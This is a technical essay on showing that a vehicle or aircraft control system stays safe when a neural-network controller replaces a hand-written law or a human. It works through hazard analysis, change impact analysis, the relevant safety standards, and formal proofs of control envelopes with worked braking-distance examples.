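Analysts then turn each row into a requirement. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) writes requirements that state when a controller shall provide a command and when it shall not. From the second row, engineers might write that the controller shall not brake hard on a clear road when another vehicle is close behind. This records the purpose of the driver's glance in the mirror, which may never have appeared in a specification. The network cannot meet this requirement by itself, so the engineers would have to add a rear sensor or show that another safeguard covers the case.

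Alves and colleagues applied STPA to the command to lower an aircraft's landing gear, as an illustration rather than a complete analysis. They drew separate connections for the pilot and the machine even where both could give the same command, because the pilot presses a button and the machine sends a message over a network. The two also receive information about the aircraft by different routes. This showed that the swap itself introduces a hazard, because the pilot and the machine may disagree about the aircraft's state and act against each other.

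An STPA takes a lot of work, and its quality depends heavily on the people doing it. Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the work by having a language model suggest hazards for an app that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards, which they narrowed to 50 under human supervision. Some were hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated, but even a very long list may be incomplete. Analysts ask the four questions only about commands they have put in the control structure. For instance, the table has no row for a train driver's reports of damaged rails unless someone lists them as an action.

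## Tracing the consequences of the change

Once engineers know what the old controller protected against, they still have to find out what else relied on it. The second premise of the preservation argument is that they have found everything the change affects, which they usually do through change impact analysis. Bohner and Arnold, in *Software Change Impact Analysis* (1996), define this as identifying a change's possible consequences, or estimating what else needs modifying to make the change. Pfleeger and Atlee, in *Software Engineering* (2006), emphasise risk, including the effects on resources, effort and schedule. Engineers replacing a controller need the first definition to list the affected items and the second to judge how much each one matters, because the list may run to hundreds of items and only some of them could hurt anyone.

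### Three ways to find what a change affects

Safety projects keep records that link each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to the test that checks it. Engineers can start from the part they are replacing and follow these traceability links to the related requirements and tests. In a car, a link from the cruise controller might lead to a limit on acceleration, and from there to a track test.

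Engineers can get more detail by tracing dependencies inside the code or model, following each signal from the block that produces it to every block that reads it. Software can do this by analysing the program's structure or recording its execution. Tracing the acceleration command might reveal an overlooked routine that switches on the brake lights when the command drops below a threshold. If a network's commands jitter around that threshold, the brake lights will flicker, even though nobody changed the routine.

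Other effects have no recorded link, and only people with experience will think of them. A brake engineer might point out that the old control law braked early and gently, which kept the brakes cool on long descents, and that nobody has tested the brakes with a controller that brakes late and hard. But expert judgement depends on who attends the meeting. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, suggests inviting a data scientist to the hazard analysis, since the other participants may not know how learned components fail.

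### Working through the swap

Suppose a car has a hand-written cruise-control law, and the driver must watch the road and brake if the law does not. Engineers replace the law with the five-input network described earlier and stop asking the driver to watch. This change removes two manual controllers, the law and the driver who backed it up.

The engineers first describe the change exactly. Two networks with the same layout can behave differently, so the description has to identify the weights, the training data and the software that runs the network. IET recommends keeping all of these under configuration control, along with third-party code and AI tools, so that engineers can always tell which version they have.

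Next, they compare the old and new controllers at each point where they meet the rest of the car: inputs, outputs, timing, hardware and people. They follow the links from each difference to hazards, requirements, tests and safety claims, and give each item one of three marks. An item *stands* if nothing it depends on has changed. It needs a *recheck* if it may still be true but the old evidence no longer proves it. It is *void* if it was about something that no longer exists.

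| What changed | What it links to | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control law | Code reviews and tests of the old law | Void | The code has gone |
| Inputs | Requirement to warn the driver when the radar reading is invalid | Recheck | The network returns a command for any five numbers, including meaningless ones |
| Outputs | Claim that braking changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per cycle | Void | The engineers removed the rate limiter with the law |
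| Timing | Requirement to issue a command within 0.1 seconds of each reading | Recheck | Nobody has timed the network on this chip |
| Hardware | Claim that no other program can delay a brake command | Recheck | The network shares its chip with other software |
| Driver's role | Claim that the driver brakes if the radar fails | Void | The driver is no longer watching |
| Nothing | Test that the brakes can deliver 6 m/s² | Stands | Same brakes, tyres and car |

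The timing row may turn out to be easy. A network with 1,800 weights needs fewer than 2,000 multiplications per command, which takes a modern chip very little time. A much larger network that processes camera images could take much longer. The car in the earlier example, which needed 75 metres to stop and had 76, could stop in time only if the delay was no more than 33 milliseconds.

The driver's role has the widest consequences. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could happen), and by how easily people can control it. The rating, called an automotive safety integrity level, runs from A to D, with D the strictest. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues,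 2026) reproduces the table that combines the three scores. An event with the highest severity and exposure gets a B if it is simple to control, a C if it is normally controllable, and a D if it is difficult or impossible to control. A radar failure that rated a B because an alert driver could easily brake might rate a D once an AI-based controller replaces the driver. The evidence that was enough for the B would then no longer be enough, even though the radar is unchanged.

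The radar now goes on the list of affected items, and the engineers follow its links in turn. If $A_0$ is the set of items they changed, each pass gives

$$A_{k+1} = A_k \cup \{x : x \text{ depends on something in } A_k\}$$

and they stop when a pass adds nothing. With a finite number of items, this must happen eventually. A redesign can start the process again, however. If the radar cannot meet level D, the engineers may add a second sensor, which gives the network a new input, which means retraining it.

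A link shows only that an effect could pass from one item to another. If engineers followed every link, they would often recheck nearly the whole car, so at each item they have to decide whether the effect stops there. The last row of the table contains such a decision. The brakes can still deliver 6 metres per second squared when cool, but the brake engineer's remark about long descents suggests that the test should be reviewed.

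### Claims in the assurance case

Many of the links are in the assurance case, which DNV, a certification company, describes as a structured argument that connects claims like "the system is safe" to evidence, assumptions and reasoning. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and test results and analyses at the bottom. Because the assumptions are written down, someone removing the driver can search for every claim that depends on having one.

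How much of the tree still applies depends on where the old system's safety came from. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) compares two simplified, hypothetical upgrades of an already assured control system. In both, the AI takes over control, the old control logic stays installed, and a monitor selects which of the two has control in each cycle.

In the first design, a separate safety function, like the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, protects the plant whatever the controller does. Winther and Fredriksen argue that the claims about this function survive and that engineers only have to add that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. In the second, there is no separate safety function, and the old control logic itself kept the plant safe. Engineers then have to support three new claims:

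- The monitor hands control back before the plant reaches an unsafe state.
- The old logic can avoid the unsafe state from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

The second claim needs new evidence even though the old logic is unchanged. Before the upgrade, that logic controlled the plant all the time and could act early. Now it takes over only after the AI has brought the plant close to danger, a situation that may rarely have arisen in the logic's years of reliable operation.

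The first design looks almost free of new safety work, but one link is easy to miss. IET warns that an AI system can increase the number of times a safety function has to act, and with it the risk that the function acts wrongly. For a protective function that steps in only occasionally,

$$\text{dangerous failures per year} = \text{demands per year} \times \text{probability of failure per demand}$$

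Suppose the function fails once in 1,000 demands. If the old controller called on it once a year, engineers would expect a dangerous failure about once in 1,000 years. If the AI calls on it 20 times a year, they would expect one about every 50 years, even if the AI does not interfere with the function. Winther and Fredriksen treat extra demands mainly as a reliability problem, and they include the monitor and the old logic to keep demands down. If the safety figures depend on the monitor keeping demands down, the assurance case has to include a claim that it does.

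Engineers also need to know whether they can stop following links at a component that earlier work labelled as not safety-relevant. Winther and Fredriksen give adaptive cruise control as an example of a function that is not critical by itself, because separate collision avoidance manages safety. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm are more suspicious of such labels. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, the car offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The ISO 26262 analysis gives this failure the lowest rating, which calls for ordinary quality management and no special safety requirements, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

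Yet the car may leave its lane and hit something. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough, and it requires a further assessment of the remaining risk from the same event. The case is hypothetical, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the assessment finds the risk too high. Their warning still applies when an AI-based controller replaces a manual one, because a low rating that relies on the driver may be wrong once the driver's job changes.

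### Why a network weakens the method

So far, the network has been one item on the list. This works well enough for replacing the manual controller, but it causes problems when engineers want to change something inside the network.

Suppose the old cruise law made the car follow too closely in bends. An engineer could add a rule that increases the desired gap by 10 metres when the steering angle exceeds some value. Anyone reading the code could see that the rule does nothing on a straight road, so the earlier tests on straight roads would still be valid.

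If the network has the same fault, engineers add examples of bends to the training data and train it again. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight $w$ by a small step

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ measures the network's error on the examples and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nearly all of the 1,800 weights may move, and the same weights also produce the commands on straight roads. No group of weights belongs to the requirement about bends, so engineers cannot show by inspection that the other requirements are unaffected. A single retraining can touch all of them.

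The FAA report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a simulated camera image. Four of the networks were each trained on images from one condition: morning, afternoon, overcast or night. A fifth was trained on all four sets. On night images, the fifth network's average squared error was 15.7, compared with 21.6 for the network trained only on night images. In each of the other conditions, its error was higher than that of the network trained only on that condition: 3.2 compared with 2.3 in the morning, 3.7 with 3.3 in the afternoon, and 2.7 with 1.2 under overcast skies. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there was only one network of each kind. But an engineer who added the extra data to improve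 performance at night, and then retested only at night, would have missed the higher errors in the other three conditions.

Engineers normally develop aviation software by breaking each requirement down into more detailed ones until these describe the code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that such requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data, and that these systems may be sensitive to model updates. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to this shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

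Impact analysis still works outside the network, where engineers can trace the links between signals, chips and people. Inside the network, it is safest to mark every requirement the network helps to meet as "recheck" after any retraining. IET suggests automating the rechecks by running each new version through the original tests with the original pass marks. Engineers can also feed the old and new networks the same readings and look for large differences, as the developers of the AIDANET insulin system did. Both methods cover only the cases that someone includes. Engineers have less to recheck if the car's safety proof is about a control envelope, because they only have to check that the new network stays inside it.

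### Modifying a certified system

Standards for safety-related systems already require impact analysis. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that use electrical or programmable equipment, and many industries have their own versions of it. According to IET, engineers working to IEC 61508 must analyse how a proposed modification or upgrade would affect functional safety, then return to the appropriate phase of development and repeat the work from there. If replacing the controller introduces a new hazard, they return to the hazard analysis, near the beginning.

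ISO 26262 similarly has engineers assess how each change affects safety before they approve it. Aviation authorities use DO-178C as their main document for approving airborne software. It calls for developers who modify existing software to analyse the effects on requirements and architecture, and to reverify the affected area, which may be larger than the part they edited.

These rules assume that engineers can tell what a change will affect and that changes are discrete events, but a controller that learns during operation changes continually. IET concludes that such learning is inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards wherever it can affect safety, because each change would need an impact assessment and new checks before the system returned to service. Winther and Fredriksen would allow it because their architecture treats the AI as a black box and makes safety depend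 on other components. The two positions are compatible if the safety argument rests entirely on those components. Even then, a controller that keeps learning can change how often they have to act.

Operating conditions can change even if nobody modifies the system. Sensors age, and what they measure changes with the seasons. Nobody files a change request for this, so nobody starts an impact analysis. IET advises operators to monitor incoming data for this drift, and to retrain, retest and update the assurance case before returning the system to operation.

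For parts of a system that existing standards do not fit, IET points to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. Under its guidance, engineers should apply existing standards wherever they can, which in the car would include the chip and the ordinary code that runs the network. Elsewhere, they should identify the principles behind the standards and justify another way of meeting them. If they can't do that either, they should keep the AI away from anything that affects safety. The report does not set requirements, but in 2024 ISO and IEC were turning it into preliminary requirements, with publication planned for 2026.

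### What the AI-specific guidance adds

For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 to supplement ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full standard. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise two of its provisions that bear on impact analysis. Developers must link each AI safety requirement to dataset requirements, in both directions, and they must have any modified AI system approved again before releasing it.

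The first provision restores some of the traceability lost with the network. Engineers can't identify which weights make a car keep its distance in rain, but they can identify which images or recordings were meant to teach that behaviour. If they later find that a batch of rain recordings was mislabelled, they can use the links between data and requirements to find which requirement to check first. Correcting the batch may still affect other requirements, because retraining can change all the weights.

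Numerical requirements make the new round of checks more definite. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example requirement for a component that decides whether a car is inside the area where a feature may operate. The component must be right at least 99% of the time and wrong at most once in ten hours. If it decides five times a second, it makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and the 99% requirement alone would permit 1,800 errors. A retrained network could easily still meet that requirement while far exceeding the limit of one error in ten hours.

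EASA's rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. EASA says it published the first set, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, and it expects these rules to maintain the current level of aviation safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses on 10 September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

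The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A controller that replaces a pilot altogether would come under what EASA calls Level 3, advanced automation, in which people have little or no opportunity to intervene. European aviation has no proposed rules for Level 3 yet, only draft guidance in Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026), which also addresses reinforcement learning. EASA released the draft in June and accepted comments until 12 August.

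The FAA's runway report, dated July 2026, gives the most detail of these documents on what to do when requirements cannot be traced into a network. It is research on a hypothetical system and does not represent FAA policy. After touchdown, three cameras photograph the runway, and each camera's network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A conventional flight management system combines the estimates, and a conventional autopilot steers the aircraft.

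Paul and colleagues argue for the network's safety using three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards. *Intent* means the specified behaviour is what people actually want. *Correctness* means the network meets the specification under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means any part the specification does not require causes no unacceptable harm. In ordinary software, engineers can look for such parts by searching for code that does not trace back to a requirement. They cannot do this with a network, so Paul and colleagues list the ways it could contribute to an accident and write a requirement against each.

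Some of these requirements apply to the training data, which must include all known variations that could affect the output. Others apply to downstream equipment, because a network can produce a wrong output for an ordinary image and nothing inside the network can detect the error. The flight management system must therefore announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

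Confining the network between conventional components limits how far a change spreads. The flight management system and autopilot keep their existing certification route, and their evidence can remain valid after the network is retrained, as long as the network's outputs keep the same meaning and range. Changes outside the network can also affect it. Its images first go through several processing steps, and Paul and colleagues warn that the verified properties may no longer hold if these steps differ between testing and flight. A new camera could therefore invalidate the network's evidence even if the network's weights stay the same.

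The argument for innocuity depends on a complete list of failures, and Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove any such list complete. The downstream requirement also has gaps. If the three networks are copies of one another, an unusual runway marking could cause all three to produce the same wrong answer. When the system does announce a failure, it replaces misleading steering data with no steering data. The report's hazard table rates both as catastrophic, so the announcement helps only if a pilot or another system can take over the steering in time.

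## Modelling the system and deriving the set of safe actions

With a control envelope, engineers can skip much of this rechecking, because retraining a network changes neither the envelope nor its proof. But the proof is about a mathematical model, and the third premise of the preservation argument is that this model covers the real plant and its surroundings. The model therefore has to describe how the plant moves, how often the controller acts, and what other road users might do. Engineers can then use it to calculate which actions are safe.

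### Hybrid automata and hybrid programs

A hybrid automaton is a diagram of a hybrid system. Each node is a mode, such as the speed mode or spacing mode of a cruise controller, and contains the differential equations for motion in that mode and a condition that must hold while the system stays there. Each arrow is a possible transition to another mode or back to the same one. It has a guard, which determines when the system may make the transition, and sometimes a reset, which changes a variable. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) gives the example of a bouncing ball. The automaton has one mode, in which the ball moves under gravity, and one arrow back to that mode. The guard requires the height to be zero, and the reset changes the velocity from $v$ to $-cv$, where $0 \le c < 1$, so the ball turns round and loses speed.

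Hybrid programs describe the same systems as text. Platzer translates automata into programs because a proof about a program can follow its structure and deal with one part at a time. The programs have seven building blocks:

| Construct | Notation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $?Q$ | Continues if $Q$ is true and otherwise discards the run |
| Assignment | $x := e$ | Sets $x$ to the value of $e$ |
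| Free choice of a value | $x := *$ | Sets $x$ to any real number |
| Differential equation with a domain | $x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q$ | Changes $x$ continuously for any length of time while $Q$ stays true |
| Choice | $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| Sequence | $\alpha;\beta$ | Runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| Loop | $\alpha^*$ | Repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero |

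A free choice followed by a test restricts a variable to a range. For example, $a := *;\ ?(-8 \le a \le 3)$ sets the acceleration to any value from −8 to 3. Engineers can use this to model a control envelope or another driver's unpredictable decisions.

Differential dynamic logic adds formulas about these programs. The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every run of the program $\alpha$. A safety claim usually has the form $A \rightarrow [\alpha]\varphi$, which means that if $A$ holds at the start, $\varphi$ holds after every run. As Prebet and Platzer explain, a differential equation may stop after any length of time, so if $\varphi$ holds whenever the equation stops, it also holds throughout the movement.

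A second formula, $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$, means that at least one run of $\alpha$ ends with $\varphi$ true. Platzer uses it to show that a car controller which always stops before a stoplight can also pass any given point if the light is far enough away. A controller that never moves would satisfy the safety claim but not this one.

### A car that chooses its velocity

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its position on a line is $p$, and its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, with immediate effect. The controller acts at least once every $T$ seconds, and the safety property is $p > 0$. The whole system is

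$$\big(\,v := *;\ ?(p + Tv > 0);\ t := 0;\ \{p' = v,\ t' = 1\ \&\ t \le T\}\,\big)^*$$

The first two steps are the control envelope, which lets the controller choose any velocity that would keep the position positive even if the car held that velocity for the full $T$ seconds. The remaining steps reset a clock and move the car until the controller acts again.

Suppose the car is at $p = 3$ metres and $T$ is 0.5 seconds. A velocity of −4 metres per second passes the test because 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, but −7 fails because 3 + 0.5 × (−7) = −0.5. The envelope at this position is all velocities above −6 metres per second.

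The safety claim is that if $T > 0$ and $p > 0$ at the start, then $p > 0$ after any number of cycles. Prebet and colleagues prove this by induction, with "$T > 0$ and $p > 0$" as the invariant. The invariant holds at the start by assumption and implies $p > 0$, so they only need to show that one cycle preserves it.

The rules of the logic turn this into arithmetic. The free choice becomes "for every $v$", and the test becomes an assumption. The differential equation becomes its solution, which puts the car at $p + tv$ after $t$ seconds. The proof therefore has to show that $p + tv$ is positive for every $t$ from 0 to $T$, given that $p$ and $p + Tv$ are both positive. This follows from

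$$p + tv = \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big)\,p + \frac{t}{T}\,(p + Tv)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is positive too.

The proof would fail without the limit on $t$, because at −4 metres per second the car reaches zero after 0.75 seconds unless the controller acts again. If $T$ were 0.1 seconds, −7 would pass the test, because 3 − 0.7 = 2.3. A network that takes longer to compute than the law it replaces needs a larger $T$, so it has fewer safe actions to choose from, even if the plant is the same.

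The test must also always allow at least one velocity. If none passed, every run that reached the test would be discarded, and a safety claim about the remaining runs would mean very little. Here, the controller can always choose $v = 0$.

### Leaving room to stop

The car in this example can stop instantly, so every positive position is safe. A real vehicle needs room to brake, so its invariant has to account for braking distance. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method. First, engineers find the states from which some choice of actions can keep the system safe forever. Then, in each of these states, they allow an action only if the system will still be in one of them when the controller next acts.

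They apply this to a train that must stop before a point $e$, beyond which there may be another train. The train is at position $p$, moves at speed $v$, and can brake at rate $B$ or accelerate at rate $A$. It can stay safe if

$$e - p > \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

because the right-hand side is its stopping distance. Braking is always allowed in these states. Accelerating is allowed only if the train could do so for a full cycle and still stop in time:

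$$e - p > vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B}$$

Hand-written controllers may use a simpler margin. *Automating Verification of Cooperation, Control, and Design in Traffic Applications* (Damm, Mikschl and colleagues) models a train controller that starts braking when the remaining distance falls to 1.1 times the stopping distance. Suppose such a train brakes at 1 metre per second squared and its controller acts once a second. At 30 metres per second, the extra 10% is 45 metres, more than the 30 metres the train covers before the controller can act again. At 10 metres per second, the extra is only 5 metres and the train covers 10, so it may start braking too late. The formula with $T$ accounts for the delay at every speed.

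Some machines need a fallback other than braking. Another example in *CESAR* is a robot that moves at constant speed in a corridor with a corner and a dead end. In part of the corridor, the robot will hit a wall whichever direction it keeps to, so it has to turn at the right time. It can be guaranteed to do so only if the corridor is wider than the distance it travels in one cycle.

### How close one car may follow another

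Prebet and colleagues derive an envelope for a car on a motorway with one other car in the same lane. The controlled car's brakes are guaranteed to deliver some minimum deceleration $b$, and the lead car may brake at up to $b_f$, which is at least as large. The controlled car is at $x$ with speed $v$, and the lead car is at $x_f$ with speed $v_f$. Both cars have length $L$. If both brake, with the controlled car achieving only its guaranteed rate and the lead car braking as hard as it can, they stop without touching if

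$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} + L < x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the controlled car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared or more, and the lead car can brake at up to 8. The cars are 5 metres long, the controller acts at least once a second, and the speed limit is too high to matter. The controlled car needs up to 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, and the lead car needs at least 20² / (2 × 8) = 25. The gap $x_f - x$ must therefore exceed 40 − 25 + 5 = 20 metres. This gap is measured between the same point on each car, so the space between the bumpers must exceed 15 metres.

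At 20 metres or less, even immediate braking might not prevent a collision. Above 20 metres, braking at 5 or harder is safe. Any other acceleration $a$ may last a full second before the controller can correct it. In that time, the car covers $vT + aT^2/2$ and its speed changes to $v + aT$. The gap must therefore satisfy

$$x_f - x > vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} + L$$

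The lead car's stopping distance is still 25 metres in this formula, because in the worst case it immediately brakes as hard as it can.

| Action for the next second | Distance covered in that second | Distance to stop afterwards | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² or harder | Included in the stopping distance | 20² / 10 = 40 m | 40 − 25 + 5 = 20 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 20 − 1 = 19 m | 18² / 10 = 32.4 m | 19 + 32.4 − 25 + 5 = 31.4 m |
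| Hold speed | 20 m | 20² / 10 = 40 m | 20 + 40 − 25 + 5 = 40 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 m | 23² / 10 = 52.9 m | 21.5 + 52.9 − 25 + 5 = 54.4 m |

With a gap of 45 metres, the controller may brake, hold its speed or accelerate at up to about 1.1 metres per second squared. The formula doesn't apply when the car is moving so slowly that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would stop it within the second. For that case, Prebet and colleagues use the car's stopping distance at the chosen braking rate.

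The invariant is that the cars are not touching now and would not touch if both braked as described. The lead car never brakes harder than 8, so its stopping point never moves back. When the controlled car brakes at 5 or harder, its stopping point never moves forward. Any other action moves that point forward, but the controller may choose such an action only if there will be enough room at the end of the cycle, so the invariant continues to hold.

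The cars also cannot touch before they stop. To hit the lead car, the controlled car would have to be going at least as fast as the lead car on contact. Its guaranteed braking is no stronger than the lead car's hardest braking, so it would need at least as much distance to stop, and the invariant would already have failed.

That last step depends on which car has the stronger brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that a formula based only on stopping points can miss collisions when the car behind brakes harder. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the lead car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the car behind holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 8. The car behind covers 30 + 56.25 = 86.25 metres and the lead car covers 90, so a formula based on stopping points would require no space between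 the bumpers. But the car behind gains 6.7 metres on the lead car before their speeds match, so it crashes if it started 3 metres behind. Prebet and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the lead car can brake at least as hard as the controlled car is guaranteed to.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer checked the full proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs. The part about one car following another has about 21,000 steps, and KeYmaera X checked it in under 15 seconds. Fulton and Platzer write that no algorithm can settle every claim of this kind, so developers combine manual effort with automation.

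### One proof for many controllers

The derivation does not depend on how the controller chooses an acceleration, so the same proof covers any hand-written law or network that stays inside the envelope. Kabra and colleagues note that this makes it possible to verify controllers that are too complex to verify directly, because the envelope models only what matters for safety. It does not include a network's 1,800 weights. Prebet and colleagues then tested two neural networks against this car model.

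An envelope also leaves the network something to learn. Always braking hard would be safe, but *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that a network may learn to balance braking with other objectives. It can do this only if the envelope is wide enough, so Kabra and colleagues look for the most permissive conditions that are still safe. Their software can derive these conditions from a model in which they are left blank. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a wider range of control problems, treated as games between two players.

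The width of the envelope can determine whether a replacement controller passes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules under which the car behind must be ready for "unexpected, yet reasonable, braking". Its distance formula assumes that the car behind accelerates as hard as it can until it responds. With the numbers above, the formula requires 49.4 metres between the bumpers, which matches the 54.4 metres needed to accelerate at 3. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved with KeYmaera X that these rules prevent collisions between two cars in a lane. In their model, a car closer than this distance must brake. A network that held its speed with 40 metres between the bumpers would break this rule but stay inside the envelope of Prebet and colleagues, which requires only 35. Each envelope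 is safe in its own model, so violating the stricter one doesn't show that the network is dangerous.

The human driver being replaced may fall outside the envelope too. Many drivers stay two seconds behind the car ahead. At 20 metres per second, that is a gap of 40 metres, which is enough to hold speed. At 30 metres per second, the gap is 60 metres, but the envelope requires 30 + 90 − 56.25 = 63.75 metres. The two-second gap grows in proportion to speed, while stopping distances grow with the square of speed. At high speed, a controller required to stay inside the envelope would therefore have to keep a larger gap than such a driver did.

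The guarantee also has no time limit. Many other tools calculate a reachable set, which contains all the states the closed loop can reach from given starting states. *Parallel Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* (2016) explains that such tools usually compute a conservative approximation of this set over a fixed period. The cruise-control test problem, for instance, ends after five seconds, so a result for that period does not establish what happens later. Induction avoids this limit by showing that any cycle that starts with the invariant true also ends with it true, so the length of the trip does not matter. The cycles can vary in length, provided none exceeds $T$.

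### When the model's assumptions fail

The theorem applies only to a car that meets its assumptions. If any of them fails, the proof no longer rules out a collision, though one may not occur.

The model has a single lane. Suppose another car pulls in 18 metres ahead of the controlled car, with both travelling at 20 metres per second. The invariant requires a gap of more than 20 metres, and the controlled car cannot restore it instantly. If the new car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the cars collide even if the controlled car immediately brakes at 5, but they do not collide if the new car brakes at 7 or less.

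The model also includes only one other car, either ahead or behind. When the other car is behind, the safe fallback is to accelerate away from it. With one car close ahead and another close behind, the two fallbacks conflict, and the proofs for the separate cases do not establish which action is safe. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety deals with this by making each driver responsible for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, which adds the assumption that the driver behind will do so.

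The controller's measurements must be exact. If the radar reports a gap of 42 metres when the true gap is 39, the controller may hold its speed when it should be slowing down. Engineers can allow for errors of a known size by assuming the worst case. If the gap may be wrong by 2 metres and each speed by 0.5 metres per second, the controlled car may be travelling at 20.5 metres per second and the lead car at 19.5. The measured gap needed to hold speed rises from 40 to about 45.8 metres. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves safety for robots under this kind of uncertainty. But Koopman and colleagues warn that a real sensor can always produce a run of wildly inaccurate readings, however unlikely. A larger distance margin also doesn't help if the radar misses the lead car altogether.

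The braking limits must be right for both cars. If hot or worn brakes give the controlled car only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. With a gap of 25 metres, which satisfies the invariant under the assumed limits, the cars then collide if the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the lead car can brake at 10, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and every gap in the table is 5 metres too short. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than about 10 metres per second squared, but owners can fit better brakes or tyres, so a limit may hold for most cars but not all.

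Hills and bends also affect braking. Fulton and Platzer allow for an unknown but bounded disturbance to the car's acceleration by subtracting the worst disturbance from its braking power. With a disturbance of up to 0.5 metres per second squared, roughly the effect of a 5% downhill slope, the stopping distance becomes 20² / (2 × 4.5) = 44.4 metres. They insist on covering every possible disturbance because one that occurs only 5% of the time may still occur during a long drive.

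Finally, commands in the model take effect immediately. At 20 metres per second, the half-second lag in the cruise-control test problem would add about 9 metres to the stopping distance when the car brakes from a steady speed. Engineers would have to include the lag in the differential equations or widen the gaps to allow for it.

Engineers could protect against most of these failures by choosing very cautious limits, but the car would be much less useful. If they assumed it could brake at only 2 metres per second squared, as it might on ice, it would need a gap of 20 + 100 − 25 + 5 = 100 metres to hold 20 metres per second, even on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want to use a car that always kept to worst-case limits. They propose dividing the operating conditions into small regions, such as dry and level or wet and downhill, with separate limits and a separate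 proof for each. The car could then follow more closely on a dry road, but it would have to detect which region it was in, and a patch of ice could move it into a different region while it was braking.

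## Carrying a safety proof over to the new controller

A safety proof about a control envelope applies to a new controller only if the controller always stays inside the envelope. This is the fourth premise of the preservation argument. Engineers can state it as a refinement between two hybrid programs. If they prove the refinement, they don't have to repeat the proof about braking distances.

### The refinement rule

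Differential refinement logic extends differential dynamic logic with formulas of the form $\alpha \le \beta$, which mean that $\alpha$ refines $\beta$ (it reaches only states that $\beta$ can also reach). Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, reworked the logic so that KeYmaera X could support it. Its rule for carrying safety over is

$$\alpha \le \beta \;\rightarrow\; \big([\beta]\varphi \rightarrow [\alpha]\varphi\big)$$

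If system A refines system B and every run of B ends safely, then every run of A ends safely. Because A refines B, the final state of any run of A is also the final state of some run of B, so it is safe.

Here, A is the new controller in its loop, and B is the envelope in the same loop. Since the plant is the same in both, engineers only have to compare the controllers:

$$\text{if } \mathit{new} \le \mathit{envelope}, \text{ then } (\mathit{new};\mathit{plant})^* \le (\mathit{envelope};\mathit{plant})^*$$

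Carrying the proof over requires comparing one decision of the new controller with one decision of the envelope. This comparison involves no differential equations, only arithmetic, such as showing that the controller holds a speed of 20 metres per second only when the gap exceeds 40 metres.

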